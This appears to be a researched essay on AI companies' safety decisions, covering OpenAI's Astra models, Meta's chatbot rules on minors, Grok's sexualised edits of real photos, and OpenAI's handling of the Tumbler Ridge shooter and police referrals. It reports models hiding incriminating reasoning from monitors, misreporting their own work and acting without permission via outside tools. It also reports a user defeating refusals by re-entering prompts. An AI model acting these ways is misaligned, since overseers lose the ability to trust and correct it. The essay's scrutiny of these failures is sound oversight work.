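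In August 2026, OpenAI paused parts of its work on its Astra model because of the model's hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes this as possibly the first public example of a leading developer slowing down for that reason. OpenAI released the model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for that release mentions a "blocking alignment evaluation process" that similar models must pass before even OpenAI's own staff may use them. Alignment here means how well a model follows what people want it to do.

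The same document shows that OpenAI still weighs some risks. Astra was better than its predecessor at hiding incriminating information from the systems that monitor its reasoning. OpenAI said it took this trend seriously, but released the model because it broke security and safety restrictions less often overall. That may have been reasonable, since a better-behaved model needs less monitoring. But rather than treating the ability to monitor the model as a fixed requirement, OpenAI accepted less of it in exchange for better behaviour.

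Later that month, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) describes the cancellation as a rare case of a major developer dropping a new model over safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. Jain also said it was more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

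In May 2025, OpenAI's tests for deception rarely stopped it from launching a model, and the company promised to change that. Sixteen months later, deception was one reason it held back a launch. This is good evidence that OpenAI kept part of its promise, although it was also under other pressure to hold the model back. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and it announced the decision a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026).

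The cancellation is weaker evidence of how companies treat harm to vulnerable users. An agent that lies about its work and exceeds its instructions annoys paying customers, so there were both safety and sales reasons to wait. HH was different because its fault also made people come back. OpenAI's record with teenagers is less encouraging. In October 2026, Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after it failed in five key areas of testing (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

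### Meta's rules on chatbots and children

Meta had detailed written limits for its chatbots, but some were too permissive. In August 2025 Reuters reported on "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal document of more than 200 pages that told staff and contractors what the chatbots could acceptably say. The report, reprinted as Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, found that the rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

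Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It removed the passages on children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said that these passages were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which prohibit sexualised role play between adults and minors. He acknowledged that Meta had enforced its policies inconsistently. The Decoder (2025) reported that Meta later changed its chatbots to block romantic conversations with teenagers.

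Several departments approved the rules, so it is hard to dismiss them as one writer's carelessness. The document said its standards weren't necessarily "ideal or even preferable", so some approvers may have thought they were only defining the worst tolerable answer. But that is what a fixed limit is supposed to define. Meta could evidently write a clear prohibition when it wanted one, since the same rules required the chatbot to refuse a request for a topless picture of Taylor Swift and suggested showing her holding an enormous fish instead.

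Senator Josh Hawley demanded every draft of the standards, and the names of those who approved them (Hawley (2025), in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*). More of the history came out in January 2026, when a court in New Mexico made public some internal messages that the state's attorney general had obtained for a lawsuit against Meta. The attorney general alleges that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", its chief executive, rejected its safety staff's recommendations. A Reuters story, republished as DZRH News' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), describes the messages:

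- In January 2024 the head of child safety policy, Ravi Sinha, wrote that it wasn't defensible to create romantic chatbots with under-age characters for adults. Meta's global safety head, Antigone Davis, agreed that staff should push to block them.
- A summary of a meeting in February said that Zuckerberg wanted the company to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to stress choice and non-censorship.
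- In March an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls to turn the chatbots off, and that the managers in charge of generative AI had refused, calling it Zuckerberg's decision.
- Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, asked whether sexual conversation with teenagers was really what Meta wanted its products "to be known for".

Stone accused the state of cherry-picking. He said that even these documents showed Zuckerberg telling staff to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users and to stop adults from creating under-age characters for romance. One of the February messages does report those views, but the filing includes nothing that Zuckerberg wrote, so the evidence about the decisions is second-hand. Quartz reported that a New Mexico jury later ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer law, but that verdict doesn't establish who made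 the decisions about chatbots.

If the messages are accurate, Zuckerberg wanted limits on explicit conversation with younger teenagers and on romance between adults and under-age characters, but resisted further restrictions in the name of choice. The argument from adult freedom gives little support for refusing parental controls, since even Mill excluded children from it. Clegg objected on grounds of reputation, predicting a backlash. Meta released the chatbots anyway, and the backlash followed. In January 2026, nearly two years after the launch, Meta removed teenagers' access to its AI companions until it could build a new version.

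### Grok's images of people who never used it

Unlike users of ChatGPT and Meta's chatbots, the people whom Grok undressed in edited photographs were often missing from its developer's figures. Grok is the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which built its image editing tools into Musk's social network, X, in December 2025. Any account holder could then post somebody's photograph and ask Grok to put that person in a bikini or a sexual pose, and the result appeared publicly.

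The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that seemed to show children. According to The Decoder, it used AI to help analyse a sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok had produced. It found 101 that probably showed children. Sampling error alone means the true number for children could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes by the AI classifier could shift it further. Belanger (2026), in *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue*, warns that the 3 million may be inflated, but even a tenth of that would affect many people.

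Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin report in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* that safety teams at X had repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. X's filters mostly worked by matching pictures against a database of known abuse material, so they wouldn't detect a newly edited photograph. The safety teams also struggled to work out whom to contact at xAI. Someone who worked on Grok's image generator had been seeing requests to undress people since the spring, and estimated that the generator complied with about 90% of them.

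Meanwhile Musk was promoting a new measure, "user active seconds", which recorded how long people spent talking to Grok. By that standard the image tools may well have looked like a success. Average daily downloads of the Grok app were 72% higher between 1 and 19 January than on the same days in December, though some of the rise may have come from publicity or a new model. A measure of usage can't capture harm to a woman who has never opened the app, and an A/B test on the users who request such pictures would probably show that they like the results.

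Someone who weighs benefits and harms can avoid this mistake by counting everybody affected. A simpler solution is a fixed limit that bars the tool from making sexual images of real people who haven't agreed to them. This doesn't require estimating how many people would suffer or how much others would enjoy the pictures. Applying the limit is harder, because users look for ways around any filter. Still, Ashley St. Clair, a writer and one of the victims, told PBS that Grok had confirmed she didn't consent, promised to stop, and then made more images.

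Musk and xAI didn't respond to detailed questions from Siddiqui and colleagues. Musk said publicly that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, that Grok refuses to produce anything illegal, and that if someone hacks its prompts to get an unexpected result, "we fix the bug immediately". KEYT reported that an anonymous source told CNN that Musk had pushed back internally against guardrails for Grok. xAI and X said they removed illegal material and permanently suspended the accounts responsible.

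On 8 January, X limited Grok's image tools to paying customers, which critics saw as charging for abuse. A week later, after several governments had begun investigations, the company said it had stopped the Grok account on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes, including for paying users (Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026)). Siddiqui and colleagues found that Americans could still make such images in the separate Grok app. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit images still on Grok's platform.

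The EU's Digital Services Act already required X, as a very large platform, to assess its services for this kind of danger. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, examined X's three annual reports and found that none of them assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". A duty to assess risks does little if the company can choose which products to assess. The European Commission's investigation had not produced a result by December 2026.

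### Who can stop a launch

The four decisions compare roughly as follows:

| Product | Who objected | What the company did | When it changed course |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o update | Staff responsible for ChatGPT's tone | Released it after good A/B results | Within days, after users complained |
| Meta's companion chatbots | Child safety staff and the head of global policy | Released them | Over a year later, after press reports |
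| Grok's image tools on X | X's safety teams | Released them | After about two weeks of public outcry |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers who tested its alignment | Cancelled the release | Before release |

In the first three cases, the people closest to the problem could give advice but couldn't stop the launch. At Meta and xAI, the reports suggest the chief executive personally favoured fewer restrictions, and nobody below him seems to have had the power to overrule him. At OpenAI in 2025, it isn't clear who made the final decision. A safety team's authority may matter more than its size. xAI's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, but it dealt mainly with dangers such as cyberweapons. The warnings about sexual images came from X, which had enough people who understood the risk.

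With GPT-6.1 Astra, by contrast, researchers had test results showing that it was worse than the previous model. A manager can more easily overrule a colleague who says a chatbot feels off than one who can show that it deceives users more often than before. Companies should therefore turn staff's worries into tests where they can. But staff will sense some of the worst faults before any test measures them, as happened with sycophancy, and a company that acts only on test results will release models with those faults. The reports also do not say whether Jain could have cancelled the model if Altman had wanted to release it.

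These cases can't show how often safety staff win, because newspapers seldom report on launches that a company quietly stops. OpenAI, for example, discarded many versions of GPT-4o before HH, some of them presumably for poor safety scores. The public record is also fullest for OpenAI, partly because it published its own explanation and let some employees talk to reporters. Much of what is known about Meta comes from an internal document and a lawsuit, and much of what is known about xAI comes from former employees. It would therefore be unfair to conclude that OpenAI overrules its safety staff more often than Meta or xAI does.

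To give its safety staff real power, a company could name one person who may block a release without the product manager's agreement, and write down the grounds for blocking before the test results come in. The chief executive could probably still overrule that person, but would have to give the board written reasons. Outside auditors could then count how often safety staff objected to a launch and how often the company went ahead anyway, and record what happened to users afterwards. OpenAI, Meta, SpaceX (which now owns xAI) and three other companies have agreed to hire such auditors.

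## When a company should act on a dangerous user

If an AI company's staff suspect that a user is planning to hurt somebody, they can make the model refuse the user's requests, close the account or tell the police. A mistaken police report can do more harm than a mistaken refusal because it can bring armed officers to an innocent person's door. OpenAI closed one such account in June 2025 without telling the police. Eight months later, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia.

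### How companies find misuse

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the company's process. Automated tools much like Anthropic's scan what users write and how they behave. When a tool flags something, a trained reviewer reads it together with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the case, close the account or refer it for deeper investigation. OpenAI tells the police when it sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Users can appeal against a ban.

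Reading private conversations is intrusive, so companies such as Anthropic also look for patterns in summaries. Anthropic's Clio system, described in 2024, leaves names and other private details out of the summaries and shows analysts only groups of similar conversations above a minimum size. Anthropic used it to find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines. The method works well for coordinated abuse but badly for one person planning a shooting. It is designed to hide anything that only one person is doing, so somebody has to read that person's messages.

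American law requires online companies to report child sexual abuse material they find. OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. It made over 200 referrals to law enforcement about possible violence in the third quarter. Part of the reason for the difference is that an abuse image is illegal in itself, while a description of a shooting may be a scene from a novel, so staff have to predict what the writer will do before reporting them.

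### What threat reports show

Companies also publish threat reports about misuse they have found. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) describes a February 2026 report in which OpenAI said it had banned accounts linked to romance scammers, influence operations and Chinese law enforcement. Some account holders had posed as law firms or American officials. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who wanted help with a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user also asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations, and OpenAI inferred from those reports a "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained" effort to suppress dissent.

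Reports like this help other companies and likely victims by showing what offenders are trying. They can't show how common misuse is, because they cover only people the company caught, and the company chooses which cases to publish. OpenAI learned about the wider Chinese operation because somebody pasted the operation's paperwork into a chatbot. A more careful operator who asked only for translations would have revealed much less.

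The hardest thing to learn from a threat report is how much the model added to what the offender could already do. Suppose a gang defrauded 20 people a month with its own scripts and now defrauds 24 with ChatGPT's. A report could truthfully link the gang's account to 24 victims a month, but ChatGPT would have added only four. If the gang had previously been unable to write in its victims' language, ChatGPT might have added all 24. Investigators would need to know how many people the gang was defrauding before it opened the account, and they seldom do.

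An estimate of how much work the model did doesn't settle this either. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude for 80% to 90% of the work in a spying campaign. A state with many skilled hackers might have run the same campaign without Claude, only more slowly. Refusals are just as hard to interpret, because a user ChatGPT refuses may give up or switch to another company's chatbot.

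### The Tumbler Ridge case

Over several days in June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's automated system flagged her account, and reviewers read the conversations. About a dozen employees discussed what to do, and some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which relies on Wall Street Journal reporting. Mother Jones (2026) reports that company leaders decided the case didn't meet the threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm. OpenAI closed the account but did not contact the police. It later said that it keeps the threshold high because alerting the police more often could cause unintended harm (The Standard).

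Van Rootselaar opened a second account, and OpenAI's system for catching people who return after a ban did not detect it. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister in a letter that OpenAI found the account only after the shooting, when her name became public.

On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and her half-brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant, wounded about two dozen other people, and killed herself.

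O'Leary said in her letter, sent 16 days later, that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible. A user no longer had to mention the target, means and timing of an attack before the company would call the police. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June to the police. The company also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. In April Sam Altman apologised to the town, writing that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" (Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*).

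O'Leary wrote in the letter that OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with outside experts "several months ago", which probably means before the shooting. She didn't say whether anybody had reviewed the accounts that OpenAI had banned under the old criteria again. A second review would have taken fairly little work, because reviewers had already read the conversations, and it might have brought this case to the police in time.

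It is less certain that the police would have prevented the attack. *Mass Murderer's Chilling ChatGPT Logs Revealed* (Dupré, 2026) reports that officers had visited the family home several times over mental health concerns and had once temporarily taken away the family's guns. A referral could have given them the new information that the attacker was describing mass shootings in detail. They might have acted on it or only filed it.

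### What the chat logs add

OpenAI asked the court to keep Van Rootselaar's conversations sealed, citing privacy law and the police investigation. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered them released, except for specific guidance on weapons and explosives. She noted that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

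According to the logs, Van Rootselaar told ChatGPT in December 2024 that she wanted to carry out a "historical shooting", six months before the system flagged her. Dupré reports that ChatGPT often refused her requests at first, but that she could frequently get past a refusal by re-entering the prompt. ChatGPT then wrote violent scenes with her, including attacks on malls and schools.

OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively. It says ChatGPT refused over 1,800 of the user's prompts and urged her over 500 times to get professional help, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). These numbers show that the model's training had some effect. But somebody should probably review a user whom the model has refused 1,800 times, and a company can count refusals automatically.

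After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in autumn 2025, Van Rootselaar complained about the new version and said she would switch to another AI tool. OpenAI says her use then fell by more than 90%. This suggests the newer model was less willing to join in her fantasies. It also shows the limits of refusals and bans, since a user who leaves is still dangerous and the company can no longer see what she is doing.

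### The lawsuits and who made the decision

Families of seven people killed or injured in the attack sued OpenAI and Altman in April, alleging negligence and aiding and abetting. They claim that GPT-4o, the model the attacker used, played a crucial role (Michigan Public, 2026). On 2 September, thirty people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed more suits. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the new suits on OpenAI, which he said had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

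OpenAI asked the California court to dismiss the cases, arguing that they belonged in British Columbia because they concerned the province's police, gun rules, schools and mental health care (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). Four days after that report, the province announced its own California suit over OpenAI's failure to notify the police (*Attorney General’s statement on B.C. filing legal action against OpenAI*, reprinted in Rossland Telegraph, 2026). The province's choice of court makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that the province's interests require a trial in British Columbia.

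More seriously, the September suits also allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that officials responsible for public relations overruled them. The suits allege that either Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, or someone under him made the decision, and that Altman approved it.

OpenAI denies this. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the decision or that the investigators reported to him. Kwon said that the investigators report to him and that public relations played no part. In court, OpenAI also denied that Altman was involved or that it was protecting its valuation or image, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

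The plaintiffs make their claim about Lehane "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party believes but can't yet prove. Kwon's denial is specific enough to check against OpenAI's organisation charts and messages. Until a court sees those, neither version should count as established. Both are consistent with press reports from February that some employees wanted to call the police and leaders decided not to. In an amended complaint filed on 8 December, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI rejected the investigators' recommendation twice. A hearing on OpenAI's motion to dismiss is due on 11 February 2027.

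British Columbia's privacy commissioner has also had trouble getting documents from OpenAI. The commissioner asked the company in February for details of its policies and of ChatGPT's interactions with Van Rootselaar, and ordered it to hand them over in September. OpenAI is challenging the order in court (The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026)).

### The therapist's duty to warn

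OpenAI argues that it doesn't have a psychotherapist's duty to warn when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. That duty comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which California's Supreme Court decided in 1976. A student, Prosenjit Poddar, had told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist informed the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her about two months later.

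The court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The judges wrote that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins". California later narrowed the rule by statute to serious threats against reasonably identifiable victims.

The comparison between OpenAI and a therapist is only partly convincing. A therapist agrees to treat someone, meets them repeatedly and has the training to judge whether they mean what they say. OpenAI's reviewers had never met Van Rootselaar and saw only text. But they had read that text closely enough to ban her, and some of them believed the danger was real. A company that has assigned trained people to assess a threat can't easily claim to be a mere conduit.

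Even under the therapist's rule, the plaintiffs might not win. OpenAI says that more than 10,000 of Van Rootselaar's messages mentioned neither the school nor any plaintiff. If so, there may have been no identifiable victim to warn. According to the amended complaint, her last exchange with ChatGPT was on the day of the attack, in a conversation titled "School Shooting Timing". That exchange might have helped to identify a target, but it came months after the staff debate.

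The plaintiffs also argue that ChatGPT contributed to the danger, a claim that doesn't depend on the comparison with therapists. This matters because courts are generally reluctant to hold a company responsible for other people's independent acts, as law professor Colin Doyle explains in a comment republished by LMU. According to CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies* (2026), the amended complaint alleges that ChatGPT helped the shooter 3D-print a high-capacity magazine. If the plaintiffs can prove that, their case will concern not only OpenAI's failure to report her but also a risk that its own product increased, as in Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI.

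A warning to the police may not be enough. In *Tarasoff*, the psychologist called the police, but they released his patient, who later killed Tatiana Tarasoff.

### Finding 100 planners among 800 million users

A therapist may have thirty patients, but ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and this changes the problem. Suppose a chatbot has 800 million users in a given week, and 100 of them are planning an attack. An automated filter catches 99% of the planners and wrongly flags 0.01% of everyone else. These numbers are hypothetical, and the filter is probably better than any that exists.

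The filter flags 99 planners and misses one. It also flags 0.01% of the other 799,999,900 users, or about 80,000 people, so only about one in 800 flagged people is a real planner. Most flags are also false when a classifier screens for psychosis, but planners are far rarer than people with psychosis, and a mistake about them may involve the police.

Human reviewers then have to sort 80,099 cases. At ten minutes each, that takes about 13,350 hours, or more than 330 people working full time. Before a case they pass on is even as likely as not to be real, they must pass on real planners about 800 times as often as harmless users. How well they do depends partly on how cautious they are:

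| Reviewers' bar | Planners referred to police | Harmless users referred | Share of referrals that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 80 | 43% |
| Medium | 90 | 800 | 10% |
| Low | 97 | 8,000 | 1.2% |

Lowering the bar from high to medium finds 30 more planners but sends the police to 720 more harmless people, or 24 for each extra planner. Many people would accept that if the police were polite and the attacks might kill dozens. Lowering the bar again, from medium to low, finds only seven more planners and sends the police to 7,200 more harmless people, or over 1,000 for each extra planner. The police might also become so used to false alarms that they pay less attention to the real ones.

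Real reviewers would find this harder than the table implies. The filter's 80,000 false alarms come mostly from crime writers, gamers, people with intrusive thoughts and teenagers trying to shock a chatbot, and their messages can look very much like a planner's. Van Rootselaar's messages would also have looked like theirs, since much of what she wrote took the form of fiction or role play.

OpenAI's 200 or so referrals in the third quarter come to about 15 a week, far fewer than even the strictest reviewers make in this example. This comparison can't show whether OpenAI refers too few people, because nobody knows how many real planners use ChatGPT. Rijo notes that OpenAI didn't publish how many referrals led to arrests or charges, or how the total compared with earlier quarters.

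### Arguments for a lower bar

The best argument for a lower bar is that requiring a threat to be imminent can exclude real dangers. OpenAI reviewed Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025, eight months before she attacked the school. The danger was real then but probably not imminent, so OpenAI's leaders could have applied their own rule correctly and still reached a terrible result. An imminence requirement makes sense for a bystander deciding whether to tackle somebody, but less sense for a company whose report the police can follow up days later.

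OpenAI still uses the word "imminent" in its policy. Yet it says it would now refer the June account, so it must be interpreting the word loosely. It would be clearer to drop the word and ask how likely the person is to attack and how bad the attack would be.

A second argument is that the company may be the only one who knows what a user has been saying. Friends might notice that someone has become withdrawn, but they don't see months of private conversations about killing people. The police can combine a company's information with their own, such as a record of earlier visits to a house with guns. OpenAI's reviewers apparently didn't know about those visits, so they had less reason to worry than the police would have had.

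Hindsight makes both arguments seem stronger than they are. We know how this case ended, but not how many other people wrote similar things in June 2025 and never hurt anyone. Referring all such users would seem reasonable if there were 20 of them, but much harder to justify if there were 20,000.

### The costs of calling the police

A referral can lead to the detention of someone whose guilt is uncertain, as a case from Brazil shows. OpenAI told the FBI about a 36-year-old farmer who had allegedly discussed killing his young son and attacking police officers, and the FBI passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody before he was released with an electronic tag and ordered to stay away from his son. His lawyer says that he is innocent and that OpenAI supplied only his messages, not ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI linked to a report on the arrest as evidence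 that its referrals disrupt violent plots.

Reporting the man may have saved the child's life. But if the lawyer is right that ChatGPT's replies were missing, investigators couldn't tell whether he had raised the subject himself, ChatGPT had led him to it, or he was using it to write a story. A company that reports a user should send both sides of the conversation, though it has an obvious reason to withhold its own product's replies, which may be embarrassing.

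A company that operates worldwide also has to decide which countries' police it will report users to. OpenAI's February threat report described Chinese law enforcement using ChatGPT to try to silence critics. In some countries, reporting a user who talked about attacking officials could lead to torture, or could expose a dissident who was only angry. A single worldwide threshold for reporting would therefore be a mistake, and OpenAI has at least promised to take national circumstances into account in Canada.

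Monitoring affects people who never become suspects. When OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it reviewed chats and might report some to the police, Futurism reported that a public defender worried about lawyers who use AI to sort through evidence. Even without this monitoring, users don't have the confidentiality they get from a doctor. Governments sent OpenAI 75 requests for the content of users' conversations in the second half of 2025, and it disclosed data in response to 62 of them. In the first half of 2026, governments made 146 such requests. Judge Corley found that OpenAI hadn't shown that the American law protecting electronic communications applied to ChatGPT.

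People may not ask for help if they fear that their conversations will be read. This is most worrying when a man has violent thoughts he doesn't want to act on. If he expects a police visit, he may say nothing, and ChatGPT can't encourage him to see a doctor. There is some evidence of this from therapy. The economist Griffin Edwards compared American states' laws and estimated in 2014 that requiring therapists to warn potential victims had raised homicide rates by about 5%. This is one study, talking to a therapist is different from talking to a chatbot, and states differ in many other ways, but it shows that a duty to warn could cause deaths as well as prevent them.

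OpenAI has been more protective of privacy when people threaten only themselves. In 2025 it said it didn't automatically refer such cases to the police (CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*). That seems like the right default, since a crisis line or a relative will often help more than a police officer.

### Steps short of a police report

OpenAI has started to add steps between banning a user and calling the police, though much of the dispute assumes a company has only those two options. In October 2026 it said ChatGPT would be able to end conversations with users who seem fixated on violence, and it might temporarily pause their accounts after several such chats (Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026)). In April it had announced a feature that would let adults name a trusted contact for the company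 to notify when they may need support.

These steps harm an innocent user much less than a police visit does, so a company can use them on weaker evidence. They suit the crime writer, who will be only briefly annoyed, and the lonely man who needs somebody to phone him. They won't stop a determined attacker, who can open another account or use another chatbot. A ban may even make things worse if it is the company's last contact with a dangerous person, so reviewers who close an account for violence should always decide separately whether to tell someone.

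A reasonable policy would refer a user to the police only when a trained reviewer thinks an attack is a realistic possibility, even if it isn't imminent. A second reviewer from outside the product and public relations teams should check each decision, including decisions not to refer. The company should reopen old cases whenever it changes its criteria or a banned user returns. The threshold for referral would be lower than the one OpenAI applied in June 2025, but still much stricter than automatically reporting everyone a filter flags.

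OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, though Rijo notes that it hasn't committed to publishing referral numbers by country or how many accounts it bans. Those figures would help, but the most informative ones would come from following up on the company's decisions about whom to report. The police could tell the company how many referrals they judged to be genuine threats, and the company could check how many of the people it chose not to report went on to attack someone.
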